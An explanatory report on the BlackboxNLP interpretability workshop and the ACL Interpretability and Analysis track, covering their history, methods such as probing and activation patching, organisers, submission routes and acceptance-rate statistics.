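# The BlackboxNLP Workshop and the ACL Interpretability and Analysis Track

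## Two research communities and how NLP conferences select papers

BlackboxNLP, in full the Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP, is a yearly workshop on the inner workings of neural networks that process language. NLP stands for natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language. The workshop has met since 2018 alongside a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly body. In 2020 the association's main conference, also called ACL, added a submission area for the same kind of work, named "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP" (the I&A track). EMNLP, the other leading NLP conference, added one the same year.

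A neural network contains many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. When given text, the network computes more lists of numbers, called internal states, and uses them to produce an output, such as a language model's probability for each possible next word. Nobody chooses what the internal states represent, whereas older NLP systems often used features that people could recognise, such as word classes and syntactic categories. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes much of the early analysis work as a search for those same concepts inside neural networks.

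### The two communities

Researchers with ties to the ACL conferences were publishing focused studies of linguistic structure in neural models as early as 2016, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024), a short history of the field. They mostly studied recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word while updating an internal state. The most common type was the LSTM (long short-term memory network). Belinkov and Glass stress an earlier precedent. Around 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained small recurrent networks on artificial sentences and showed that their states captured grammatical number. After 2017, recurrent networks were replaced for most NLP tasks by the transformer, a new design in which components called attention heads move information between word positions. Many more people now wanted to know how such models worked, and this NLP interpretability community soon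 had its own workshop and track.

The mechanistic interpretability community came from computer vision. Chris Olah coined the name in the Circuits thread, a series of online articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. He wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier and were meeting growing scepticism. Researchers from the project then moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to transformer language models. They compared their aim to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many who joined the community came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether. They were often drawn by the argument that language models pose an existential risk that deeper understanding could reduce. Until mid-2023 the community shared most of its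 results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and at invitation-only workshops, so many NLP researchers did not know it was growing.

Methods don't reliably distinguish the two communities, since both study and intervene on models' internal states. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore classify papers by their lead authors. They count a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or AI alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to the ACL community. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), instead define mechanistic work by its aim of translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. That definition is tidier in theory, but it would include much ACL work whose authors never used the word "mechanistic".

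### How a paper gets published

NLP researchers publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals. A paper in the main proceedings of ACL or EMNLP carries the most prestige. Authors submit each paper to a track, a subject area they pick from a list, which helps match the paper to suitable reviewers. The I&A track is one of 30 areas, not counting special themes, on the current list from ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the reviewing system that the ACL conferences share.

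Reviewing and acceptance are separate steps. Authors first submit to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), where at least three reviewers read the paper without knowing who wrote it. An area chair oversees the reviewers and writes a meta-review, which summarizes their views and advises on whether a conference could accept the paper as it stands. Area chairs handle an average of seven papers in the cycle before a major conference deadline, according to ARR's *Peer review process participants*. Senior area chairs supervise each subject area but have no say over acceptance within ARR.

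Authors can then "commit" the paper, sending it with its finished reviews to a conference or workshop, or revise it and resubmit it to ARR. At ACL, the conference's own senior area chairs read the committed papers and recommend which to accept, and the programme chairs decide. ARR also has senior area chairs, but only the conference's influence which papers appear.

ACL (2026) counted 12,148 submissions for its 2026 conference. Authors committed 6,564 papers, and the programme chairs accepted 2,296 for the main conference. ACL reports an acceptance rate of 18.9%, which is a share of all submissions to the relevant ARR cycles, including papers that authors never committed. As a share of committed papers, the rate is 35%. Comparisons between ACL and a track or workshop therefore depend on which denominator is used.

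A further 2,163 papers went into Findings, the second tier of acceptance. Findings began with EMNLP 2020, which accepted 752 of 3,359 papers for the main conference and offered another 520 a place in Findings. The preface to ACL's *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2020) describes these as solid papers, without fundamental flaws, that the conference would otherwise have rejected. They counted as full publications from the start but had no presentation slot at the conference, so the organisers arranged for 139 of them to be presented at workshops. By 2026, Findings papers shared poster sessions with main conference papers. Under ACL's *Main Conference* call, any paper not accepted to the main conference is automatically considered for Findings, so authors do not apply for it.

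Workshops are smaller meetings on one subject, held next to a conference and run by their own organisers. ACL 2026 had 37. They differ from the main conference mainly in that they can accept non-archival work. Under BlackboxNLP's 2026 *Call for Papers*, an archival paper has up to eight pages, appears in the ACL Anthology (the association's online library) and cannot appear anywhere else. A non-archival abstract has two pages and stays out of the proceedings. It may describe unfinished work or a paper already published elsewhere, so a researcher can present a machine learning conference paper at the workshop too.

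BlackboxNLP takes both direct submissions and papers with reviews from ACL Rolling Review (ARR). ARR itself points out that its reviewers judge every paper as if for the ACL conference, so a paper with a low score may still be a good fit for a specialised venue.

The reviewing system is under strain. According to ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), submissions rose 62% between January and May, from 10,518 to 17,087, while the number of reviewers grew by 23% and the number of area chairs barely changed (1,415 to 1,424). Since October 2026, ARR has guaranteed a review only to submissions that provide a qualified reviewer or chair. The others enter a lottery for the remaining capacity. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record, and the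 new rule will presumably burden such authors most. ARR has broadened its reviewer qualifications to soften the effect, and authors may nominate an outside reviewer who vouches for the paper.

### Four kinds of method, one sentence

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Choosing the right form is harder when another noun comes between the subject and the verb. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) gives the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the noun closest to the verb, "cabinet", is singular but doesn't affect the verb's form. Researchers call such a noun an attractor. To choose "are", a network has to detect that "keys" is plural, keep that information past "cabinet" and use it at the verb. Papers from 2016 to 2026 have used this task with quite different methods.

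The simplest method is a behavioural test, which looks only at inputs and outputs. The experimenter feeds in "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) ran this test on an LSTM in *Under the Hood*, using sentences whose subject and verb were far apart. The LSTM gave the correct verb the higher probability in 78.1% of natural sentences and 70.7% of nonsense versions, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the content words. Guessing would give 50%, so the network had learned something about agreement that did not depend on meaning or familiar word pairs.

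A good score does not show how the model chooses the verb. The simple rule "agree with the first noun" also gives "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". That rule fails on "The guards think the key is lost", where it would give "are" instead of "is", so test suites vary the construction. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses agreement templates that cover 14 syntactic groups, including relative clauses and embedded clauses like this one. Even a perfect score on all of them would not show where in the network the model computes agreement.

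To probe a network, the experimenter freezes it, runs many sentences through it and records its internal states. The experimenter then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those states whether the subject is singular or plural. Giulianelli and colleagues used 1,000 sentences to train a separate probe for each of ten parts of the LSTM. The best probe, on the memory cell of the second layer, had an average accuracy of 91% on sentences where the network got the verb right and an accuracy of 65% on sentences where it got the verb wrong. When they trained probes for single word positions, accuracy on the failed sentences fell below chance just after the attractor. The probes therefore showed roughly when the network lost the information, which no behavioural test could have done.

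A successful probe shows that information can be read from a network's internal states, but the network may never use it. Belinkov and Glass cite a study of machine translation in which a classifier could recover tense from the system's internal states about 90% of the time, while only 79% of the translations had the right tense. The classifier may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some badly controlled probes seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a baseline such as its accuracy on random vectors.

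Finding out whether the network uses the information requires a causal intervention, which means changing the information and observing the effect. Giulianelli and colleagues already did this in 2018. When a probe predicted the wrong grammatical number after the subject, they shifted the LSTM's state towards the correct number, and subject-verb agreement improved markedly. Belinkov and Glass considered this progress from correlation towards causation, but pointed out that nobody had checked whether the change harmed the model's predictions in general.

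The version most common today is activation patching, which needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Take "The keys to the cabinet" as the clean prompt and "The key to the cabinet" as the corrupted one. The experimenter

1. runs the clean prompt and stores the output of every component,
2. runs the corrupted prompt, but overwrites the output of one component, say a single attention head, with the stored value from the clean run,
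3. measures how far the model's output moves from "is" back towards "are".

The measure is usually a difference D between the model's scores (logits) for "are" and for "is". A common way to express the recovery is

R = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean result in full. If D is 3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 after the patch, then R is 3/5, or 0.6.

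Researchers can follow information through the model by patching one place after another. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports that for English agreement, the subject noun's position matters most in the early layers. Later, attention heads at the final position bring the noun's number there, where the model predicts the verb. One of these heads writes the number along a single direction in the model's internal space, with singular at one end and plural at the other.

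A high R is evidence that the patched component carries information that affects the verb, for this pair of prompts and this measure. It doesn't show how the component computes that information or whether the same component matters in other constructions. A low R is hard to interpret because a second component may perform the same function and compensate for the first.

Circuit analysis tries to put such pieces together. It treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a circuit as the minimal subgraph responsible for a given task. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes the circuit for agreement as one that should map "from the subject token(s) to the correct verb form". Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling everything outside it, for instance by filling in values from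 corrupted prompts, and checking whether the model still predicts "are". If it does, the circuit is faithful, meaning that it behaves much like the full model on this task.

A circuit's faithfulness depends on the sentences used to measure it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) searches for its circuit in sentences of the "keys to the cabinet" type, evaluates it on separate sentences, and then tests it on relative clauses and on sentences with no intervening noun. Without that last step, a circuit that only handles prepositional phrases could be mistaken for a general agreement circuit. Even a faithful circuit is not an explanation, because it identifies the parts that suffice but not what each of them does. Comparing circuits raises a similar problem. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) correlates maps of important attention heads across languages. A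 high correlation is good evidence that the same heads matter for both languages, but weaker evidence that they perform the same computation.

Three other methods are common in this literature. Attribution scores each input word by how much it contributed to an output, as *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) does for agreement. Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's internal states to push its output towards, for example, plural verbs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's internal states using a few active features out of a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, but they still need interventions to show that the model uses those features.

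## How the BlackboxNLP workshop is organised

Three researchers from cognitive science departments started BlackboxNLP in 2018. Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University built computational models of how people process language, and had co-written the 2016 paper on agreement in LSTMs that used the "keys to the cabinet" example. Afra Alishahi and Grzegorz Chrupała worked at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Alishahi modelled how humans acquire language, and Chrupała studied networks that learn it from speech and images.

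In *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, a report on the first workshop, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) wrote that neural networks had quickly made language and speech systems more accurate, but that researchers typically understood the new systems less well than the old ones. They did not know what representations and computations the networks learned. The founders wanted to bring together people who were trying to find out, with ideas from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. The workshop covered behavioural tests, probing, and new network designs intended to be easier to understand.

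The first workshop took place in Brussels on 1 November 2018, as part of EMNLP. More than 600 EMNLP attendees signed up, a large number for a new workshop with 55 talks and posters besides its invited talks, although sign-ups measure interest rather than attendance. The organisers received more submissions than they had expected, 75 according to Alishahi and colleagues or 76 according to the preface to the proceedings, BlackboxNLP (2018). Giulianelli and colleagues won the best paper award for their work on how an LSTM tracks agreement.

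### The nine editions

BlackboxNLP has no permanent host, so its organisers need a conference to accept it each year. EMNLP has hosted every edition except the second, which took place at ACL. In March, the organisers announced on the workshop's website that EMNLP had accepted it again (BlackboxNLP, 2026). They scheduled the ninth edition for 28 October 2026 in Budapest.

The figures in this table come from the front matter of the proceedings, from 2018 to BlackboxNLP (2025). Blank cells mark missing figures.

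| Year | Host | Place | Submissions | Archival papers | Abstracts | Organisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | EMNLP | Brussels | 76 | 33 | 23 | Linzen, Chrupała, Alishahi |
| 2019 | ACL | Florence | | 29 | 16 | Linzen, Chrupała, Yonatan Belinkov, Dieuwke Hupkes |
| 2020 | EMNLP | Online | | 31, plus 1 demo paper | 9 | Alishahi, Belinkov, Chrupała, Hupkes, Yuval Pinter, Hassan Sajjad |
| 2021 | EMNLP | Punta Cana and online | | 43 | 8 | Jasmijn Bastings, Belinkov, Emmanuel Dupoux, Mario Giulianelli, Hupkes, Pinter, Sajjad |
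| 2022 | EMNLP | Abu Dhabi and online | 76 | 37 | 13 | Bastings, Belinkov, Yanai Elazar, Hupkes, Naomi Saphra, Sarah Wiegreffe |
| 2023 | EMNLP | Singapore | 66 | 29 | 17 | Belinkov, Sophie Hao, Jaap Jumelet, Najoung Kim, Arya McCarthy, Hosein Mohebbi |
| 2024 | EMNLP | Miami | | | | Belinkov, Kim, Jumelet, Mohebbi, Aaron Mueller, Hanjie Chen |
| 2025 | EMNLP | Suzhou | 99 | 28, plus 3 shared-task papers | 26 | Dana Arad, Belinkov, Chen, Kim, Mueller, Mohebbi, Gabriele Sarti |
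| 2026 | EMNLP | Budapest (scheduled) | | | | Sarti, Mohebbi, Martin Tutek, Arad, Nils Feldhus, Chen, Mueller, Belinkov |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The preface to BlackboxNLP (2019) gives 29 papers and 16 abstracts, but the table of contents lists 28 papers and the programme has 17 other presentations. Both counts total 45, so one paper presumably became an abstract after the organisers wrote the preface.

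The 2022 submission count is more doubtful. In the preface to BlackboxNLP (2022), the organisers report receiving "an impressive number of 76 submissions", but the 2018 preface has a nearly identical sentence with the same number. The match may be a coincidence, or the number may have been left over from the old preface, so any trend in submissions that relies on the 2022 figure is weakly supported.

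The workshop's size has changed little. Its organisers accepted 56 papers and abstracts in 2018 and 57 submissions of all kinds in 2025, even though submissions rose by 30% between those years. The workshop lasts one day, which limits how much it can accept. Abstracts have become a larger share of the programme, from 8 alongside 43 archival papers in 2021 to 26 alongside 28 full papers in 2025. Most authors present a poster, and only three of the 57 submissions accepted in 2025 had a talk slot.

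The table leaves out papers from Findings, the conferences' second tier of acceptance, which the organisers began giving poster space at BlackboxNLP (2020). There were 11 of these at BlackboxNLP (2021), 28 in 2022 and 19 at BlackboxNLP (2023). In 2022 they made up more than a third of the 78 talks and posters. The workshop neither reviewed nor published these papers, so they don't reflect its own selection, but the conference had chosen a good deal of the work shown at the poster session.

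### Who runs it

Twenty-four people have organised at least one edition, and only Belinkov has done it more than four times. He reviewed papers for the first workshop while at MIT, joined the organisers in 2019 and has stayed since. He has been at the Technion in Israel since 2020. His survey of early analysis methods, written with Glass, appeared in the workshop's first year.

Among the founders, Linzen organised only the first two editions, and Alishahi and Chrupała stopped after 2020. The team changed most in 2023, when Belinkov was the only one of the six organisers who had organised the workshop before. Later teams overlapped much more, with four of the six organisers in 2024 and six of the eight in 2026 returning from the year before.

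Most new organisers had already written or reviewed papers for the workshop. Giulianelli won the best paper award in 2018 and helped run the 2021 edition. Saphra presented an abstract in 2018, reviewed papers for the next two years and became an organiser in 2022. Wiegreffe, another former reviewer, joined the same year. Saphra and Wiegreffe later wrote *Mechanistic?*, the history of the two research communities. Tutek had a paper at the first workshop and joined the organisers eight years later.

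The organisers are also more junior than they used to be. The three founders were all assistant or associate professors. The 2026 team consists of four postdoctoral researchers, a doctoral student and three faculty members, according to the call for papers that BlackboxNLP circulated through the ACL.

The organisers' employers have also changed. In 2022, two of the six organisers worked at Google and Meta, and two more worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. In 2025, all seven worked at universities. No organiser in any year has listed Anthropic or OpenAI, the early centres of mechanistic interpretability, as an affiliation.

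None of the 45 reviewers listed in the 2018 proceedings appear among the 53 listed in 2025, so any consistency in the workshop's standards does not come from keeping the same reviewers. There is also no obvious institution to preserve those standards. The ACL has special interest groups, which look after a subject between meetings, but the ACL Anthology's entry for BlackboxNLP (2024) lists none. Continuity seems to depend on the organisers who stay for another year, especially Belinkov. The lists of names do not show how the organisers divide the work or choose their successors, so his influence on what the workshop accepts is unknown.

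### Ways to submit

Authors could submit a full paper directly to the 2026 workshop, commit one that already had reviews from ACL Rolling Review (ARR), or send a two-page abstract. A special track was also open to papers of up to six pages that reproduce earlier interpretability results.

A direct submission worked as follows:

1. By 17 July, the authors uploaded an anonymous paper of up to eight pages, not counting references, to the reviewing site OpenReview. It had to report results they already had rather than work they intended to do.
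2. Reviewers assessed it under double-blind review, in which neither side knows the other's identity.
3. The organisers set 8 September as the date for telling authors the outcome.
4. Authors of accepted papers could add a ninth page to answer the reviewers' comments. They had until 20 September to send the final version for the proceedings.
5. The programme committee decided which papers would be talks and which would be posters.

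Under the call for BlackboxNLP (2022), the workshop's own reviewers assess papers that don't have ARR reviews. A careful study of how one small network handles one construction may interest only people who already work on such questions, as the workshop's reviewers do. The call also invites opinion pieces about the state of the field.

Direct submission also lets authors have the same paper under review elsewhere, provided the other venue allows it. If BlackboxNLP accepts the paper for its proceedings, they must withdraw it from the other venue. On the first workshop's website, BlackboxNLP's *Revealing the content of the neural black box* (2018), the organisers allowed papers that were also under review at EMNLP, but asked authors to remember the extra work for reviewers. The rules for BlackboxNLP (2022) banned the practice for archival papers, and by 2026 it was allowed again.

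Direct submission may become more valuable after 2026 because ARR's new rule leaves some papers without a guaranteed review, and a workshop with its own reviewers can still review them. The rule took effect after the 2026 deadlines, so any rise in direct submissions would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

The second route is for papers that already have ARR reviews. Authors had until 28 August to commit a paper, six weeks after the deadline for direct submissions. The organisers were due to announce decisions eleven days later, which is feasible because the reviews already exist. This route is open only to archival papers. It lets the organisers accept a specialised paper that scored too low for the main conference.

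BlackboxNLP first worked with ARR in 2021, when two of its 43 archival papers came through it. Later prefaces do not separate ARR papers from direct submissions, so it is unclear whether ARR has become a major source of papers.

Abstracts differ most from main conference papers because they can report unfinished or already published work, which main conference proceedings do not include. They need not be anonymous and are not reviewed double-blind. Accepted authors usually present a poster and can publish the full work anywhere.

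The rules for abstracts have loosened over time. In 2018 and 2019, already published work qualified only if it came from outside NLP, for example from a machine learning conference rather than ACL. In the call for BlackboxNLP (2024), the organisers dropped that condition but asked for work that had appeared or would appear in 2024 or 2025. The 2026 call has no limit on venue or date. Abstracts began partly as a way to bring in results from neighbouring fields, and they now also let NLP researchers present their own conference papers to specialists.

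The 2018 workshop proceedings printed abstracts after the archival papers, giving 56 items in all. From 2019 the organisers put abstracts on the website instead, as the rules for BlackboxNLP (2019) explain, and that year's volume contains 28 papers. The number of archival papers fell only from 33 to 28, so most of the drop in items came from moving the abstracts.

### What the acceptance rate hides

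In 2025 the organisers accepted 57 of 99 submissions (58%). ACL's main conference accepted 35% of the papers that authors committed to it in 2026. The workshop may well be easier to get into, but these percentages don't measure how much easier. Of the workshop's accepted submissions, 26 were two-page abstracts, which do not compete for space in the proceedings and can describe work that another venue has already reviewed.

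The preface does not give the number of full papers submitted, so their acceptance rate cannot be calculated from it. Dividing the 28 accepted full papers by all 99 submissions gives 28%, which makes the workshop look stricter than ACL, but this figure is too low because the 99 include abstracts.

It is still possible to work out a minimum. Let N be all submissions, F the accepted full papers, A the accepted abstracts and S the accepted shared-task papers. At least A + S of the submissions were not full papers, so

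full-paper acceptance rate ≥ F / (N − A − S)

For 2025 this gives 28 / (99 − 26 − 3) = 28/70, or 40%. The reported totals don't show how many of the 42 rejected submissions were full papers. If all of them were, the acceptance rate for full papers was 40%. If half were abstracts, the organisers accepted 28 of 49 full papers, or 57%.

The same calculation gives a minimum of 62% for 2018 and 59% for 2023. The minimum could have fallen to 40% without a fall in the actual rate if the organisers received and rejected many more abstracts. The rate for all submissions together did fall, from 74% in 2018 to 70% in 2023 and 58% in 2025. Competition for a place at the workshop therefore increased, but these figures don't show whether this affected full papers, abstracts or both.

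The conference's acceptance rate is also ambiguous, because it depends on whether Findings papers count as accepted. If they do, ACL 2026 accepted 4,459 of 6,564 committed papers, or 68%. There is a reasonable case for including them, since Findings papers and BlackboxNLP's archival papers are both permanent publications outside the main conference proceedings. The workshop's full-paper acceptance rate in 2025 could have been either lower or higher than 68%.

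Two of the submission rules make the acceptance rate even harder to interpret. Authors see a paper's ARR reviews before deciding whether to commit it to the workshop, and those with poor reviews may not commit, which raises the rate without any change in standards. The workshop also allows papers to be under review at another venue, which can lower the rate. If the other venue accepts a strong paper first and its authors withdraw it from BlackboxNLP, the workshop may still count it as a submission.

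## How the ACL interpretability and analysis track selects papers

Before 2020, ACL's main conference had no submission area for papers that analyse models. A study of how an LSTM handles verb agreement could go to BlackboxNLP or to a conference track on another subject, such as syntax or machine learning. Reviewers in those tracks might expect a better parser or training method, which analysis papers usually don't offer.

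Joyce Chai, Natalie Schluter and Joel Tetreault, the programme chairs of ACL 2020, announced a new track for papers on interpreting and analysing models soon after the 2019 conference in Florence, where BlackboxNLP had held its second edition. In *The First Call for Papers is Out!*, under the heading "Let's face it. It's a track now", they promised these papers "a home". In the preface to *The 58th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2020), they explained that they added the track because understanding how the best models behave becomes more important as researchers push for higher performance.

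The chairs created three other tracks at the same time. Ethics and NLP covered a subject that had previously had a session and a workshop. Theory and Formalism covered linguistic and mathematical theory, which had rarely appeared at ACL. A theme track, "Taking Stock of Where We've Been and Where We're Going", was for papers assessing the field's progress. For ethics and theory, the chairs also wanted to gather reviewers who knew the subject and could judge the papers fairly, and they presumably wanted the same for interpretability.

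### The first chairs

The programme chairs chose a senior area chair for each track, who then chose the area chairs. For interpretability they picked Yoav Goldberg, who had written, with Linzen and Emmanuel Dupoux, the 2016 paper on agreement in LSTMs. Goldberg's seven area chairs were Afra Alishahi, Marco Baroni, Yonatan Belinkov, Grzegorz Chrupała, Douwe Kiela, Zachary Lipton and Adina Williams (Jurafsky, 2020, *2020Q1 Reports*).

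Three of BlackboxNLP's six organisers that year, Alishahi, Belinkov and Chrupała, also helped select papers for the new track. Alishahi and Chrupała had helped found the workshop. A fourth organiser, Hassan Sajjad, was an area chair for NLP Applications. None of the track's eight chairs belonged to the OpenAI group that was publishing the first Circuits articles that spring.

As at ACL today, area chairs wrote the meta-reviews, the senior area chair made recommendations and the programme chairs decided which papers to accept. The conference software did not let area chairs add, assign or contact reviewers, so the programme chairs, in their part of Jurafsky's report, call them "essentially meta-reviewers". The workshop's organisers could influence how the track judged a paper, but they had little control over who reviewed it.

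### The track lost 69 papers in its first year

The track received 164 submissions in 2020, 110 long papers and 54 short ones. They were 4.8% of the conference's 3,429 submissions, which made the track the ninth largest of 25. In the final count in ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020), the track has only 95 papers, the largest drop of any track in both number and proportion.

Authors withdrew some of the missing papers, and the programme chairs rejected others without review for breaking the submission rules. These two groups made up 10% of submissions across the conference, and at that rate they would account for about 16 of the 164. The other 50 or so missing papers probably went to different tracks. Senior area chairs flagged papers that seemed to be in the wrong track, and the programme chairs moved 500 to 600 of them, according to the *ACL2020 Program Co-Chairs Report* (Chai,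 Schluter and Tetreault, 2020).

The reason the interpretability track lost so many papers is uncertain. Authors may have understood "analysis" more broadly than the track's chairs did. Some papers may have been moved to reduce workload, since the programme chairs had planned for at most 15 papers per area chair. The original 164 would have meant 23 each, while 95 meant about 14. Some may also have gone to a separate track, which ended up with 58 papers, for submissions that posed a conflict of interest for their area chairs.

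The programme chairs accepted 29 of the remaining 95 papers, or 30.5%. The conference's comparable rate was 25.2%, which also leaves out withdrawn papers and those rejected without review. The more widely quoted rate of 22.7% includes them. At 25.2%, the chairs would have accepted 24 of the track's papers. A difference of five papers could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the track was easier to get into.

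### Acceptance in 2023

Authors could submit a paper directly to ACL 2023 or commit one that already had reviews from ACL Rolling Review (ARR). *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) gives the acceptance rates for direct submissions to each track. The numbers of accepted papers below are calculated from those rates.

| Track | Direct submissions | Main conference | Findings |
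|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and Analysis | 189 | 46 (24.3%) | 53 (28.0%) |
| Large Language Models | 252 | 71 (28.2%) | 53 (21.0%) |
| Machine Learning for NLP | 313 | 66 (21.1%) | 73 (23.3%) |
| All 26 listed tracks | 3,693 | 880 (23.8%) | 799 (21.6%) |

The last row is the sum of the track rows. It is smaller than the total of 4,559 that Rogers and colleagues report, which counts every direct submission, including those later withdrawn. They use the larger number to calculate overall acceptance rates, so nearly every track's rates look high by comparison.

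The I&A track had 5.1% of submissions in 2023, using the sum of the rows as the total. In the final 2020 count, it had 95 of 3,088 papers, or 3.1%. The higher 2020 figure of 4.8% comes from the count before papers moved or dropped out. If the 2023 rows are also final counts, as they appear to be, the track's share rose by about two thirds in three years.

The track's acceptance rate for the main conference was close to average, but this is weak evidence about the quality of its papers because the programme chairs gave senior area chairs a target of about 22%. Even a track full of excellent papers would have had to reject most of them or send them to Findings. Senior area chairs could put forward extra papers, and the programme chairs accepted as many of those as they could fit.

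In 2023, reviewers scored each paper separately for soundness and excitement instead of giving one overall recommendation. The programme chairs wanted every sound paper to get at least into Findings, which had more room, and the most exciting ones to go to the main conference. The I&A track had about 12 more Findings papers than it would have had at the average rate. Perhaps reviewers found analysis papers sound but not very exciting. Without scores for each track, this is a guess, and with 26 tracks, one or two gaps of this size could appear by chance.

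Rogers and colleagues also found that the senior area chair's recommendation was by far the strongest predictor of the decision on a paper, followed by the area chair's. Reviewers' average scores added little once both recommendations were known. This is partly by design, because in the final step the programme chairs mostly confirm what the senior area chairs recommend. But it gives the few people in charge of a track a lot of influence over which papers are accepted, and it explains how a paper with a positive meta-review can be rejected.

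Another 20 papers came to the track with ARR reviews. Seven got into the main conference, 11 got into Findings, and two were not accepted. This does not necessarily mean ARR was an easier route, because authors with bad reviews could choose not to commit their papers, as with BlackboxNLP. Senior area chairs at ACL now see only committed papers, which Rogers and colleagues expected to be harder to choose among than papers of mixed quality.

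### Five in six interpretability papers were in other tracks

Authors at ACL 2023 also declared what kinds of contribution their paper made, and could choose more than one. Of the 3,847 direct submissions that received a decision, 25.29% listed model analysis and interpretability, but only 4.89% were in the I&A track. Rogers and colleagues report these results as percentages, and the whole numbers below are consistent with all of them. "Accepted" includes Findings.

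| Track | Declared interpretability? | Papers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| I&A | Yes | 167 | 88 (52.7%) |
| I&A | No | 21 | 12 (57.1%) |
| Other tracks | Yes | 806 | 416 (51.6%) |
| Other tracks | No | 2,853 | 1,289 (45.2%) |

Of the 973 papers that declared interpretability, 806 were in other tracks. The I&A chairs therefore judged only about one in six.

Rogers and colleagues write that interpretability papers had an acceptance rate 4.45 points higher outside the track than inside it, but they misread their own table. The 4.45-point gap is between the 21 papers inside the track that did not declare interpretability and the 167 that did. One fewer acceptance in the smaller group, 11 instead of 12, would have lowered its rate to 52.4% and closed the gap. Papers that declared interpretability did about equally well inside and outside the track.

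In the other tracks, papers that declared interpretability did 6.4 points better than papers that did not. Rogers and colleagues suggest that reviewers appreciate analysis on top of another contribution. That is plausible, but careful authors may also be more likely to include an analysis, so the analysis itself may not be why their papers did better.

Many of the 806 papers were probably not interpretability research in BlackboxNLP's sense. An author who builds a new summarisation system and spends a page on why it fails could reasonably declare both an engineering experiment and model analysis. Counting declarations therefore overestimates the amount of interpretability work at ACL, while counting only the track's papers underestimates it. Neither count measures influence. *From Insights to Actions* (2024), which covers ACL and EMNLP papers from 2018 to 2023, studies influence through citations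 and a survey.

### The boundary with the language-model track

A competing track, "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models", appeared at EMNLP 2022. It was among the most popular of the conference's 26 tracks, with more than 200 submissions, according to EMNLP (2022). The call for papers also listed an area named "Interpretability, Interactivity and Analysis of Models for NLP", so a study of the attention heads in GPT-2 would have fitted either.

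The organisers of ACL 2023 kept the language-model track on the advice of their EMNLP counterparts, but shortened its name to "Large Language Models". They later regretted this because the original name was more inclusive. The new name dropped the word "analysis", but the overlap remained, as ACL 2023 listed "interpretability/analysis" among the track's keywords. It also listed "interpretability" under Question Answering, and both "interpretability" and "probing" under the track for word meaning.

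When a subject fitted two tracks, the organisers let authors choose, and advised them to consider their main contribution and which track was more likely to have interested reviewers. Someone studying how a language model stores facts, for example, might have to choose between reviewers who know probing and reviewers who know how companies train large models.

The choice between the language-model track and the I&A track made little difference to a paper's chances. The language-model track accepted a larger share of its direct submissions to the main conference (28.2% against 24.3%), while the I&A track accepted a slightly larger share overall (52.4% against 49.2%). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

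ARR took over most of these keywords. When it added a Language Modeling area in April 2024, it left "interpretability/analysis" out of that area's keywords, according to ACL Rolling Review's *Area Keywords at ARR* (2024). It also merged the tracks on meaning and dropped their interpretability and probing keywords. Going by the keywords, these changes made the I&A area the obvious choice for work on how language models work internally, though "robustness" was a keyword in both areas and Question Answering kept "interpretability".

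### What the keywords leave out

The I&A area had the same 15 keywords at ACL 2023 and on ARR's April 2024 list. They include probing, feature attribution, explanation faithfulness, and model-generated explanations in ordinary language. Others are adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail), calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), and topic modelling (finding recurring themes in collections of text). The area is broader than its name suggests, and an accepted paper may not involve any study of a network's internals.

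ARR's keyword list for the track omits circuits, causal interventions and sparse autoencoders. Papers on those methods are still allowed, since ARR describes its list as incomplete, and at ACL 2023 authors could choose "other" and write their own keywords. For the original 2023 list, the organisers asked each track's senior area chairs for no more than 10 to 15 keywords covering the subjects they expected to be most common. The I&A chairs evidently did not expect circuits to be among them, and ARR copied their list a year later.

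The keywords matter because they help decide who reviews a paper. At ACL 2020, software made a first assignment and senior area chairs corrected it by hand. Software of this kind usually compares a paper's title and abstract with each reviewer's earlier publications. The organisers of ACL 2023 trusted that method less, partly because a quarter of their reviewers did not have an accurate publication record online. They matched papers and reviewers on three things instead:

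1. the paper's subject, given by its track and keywords,
2. its type of contribution, such as model analysis or a new dataset,
3. its language, if the paper was about a language other than English.

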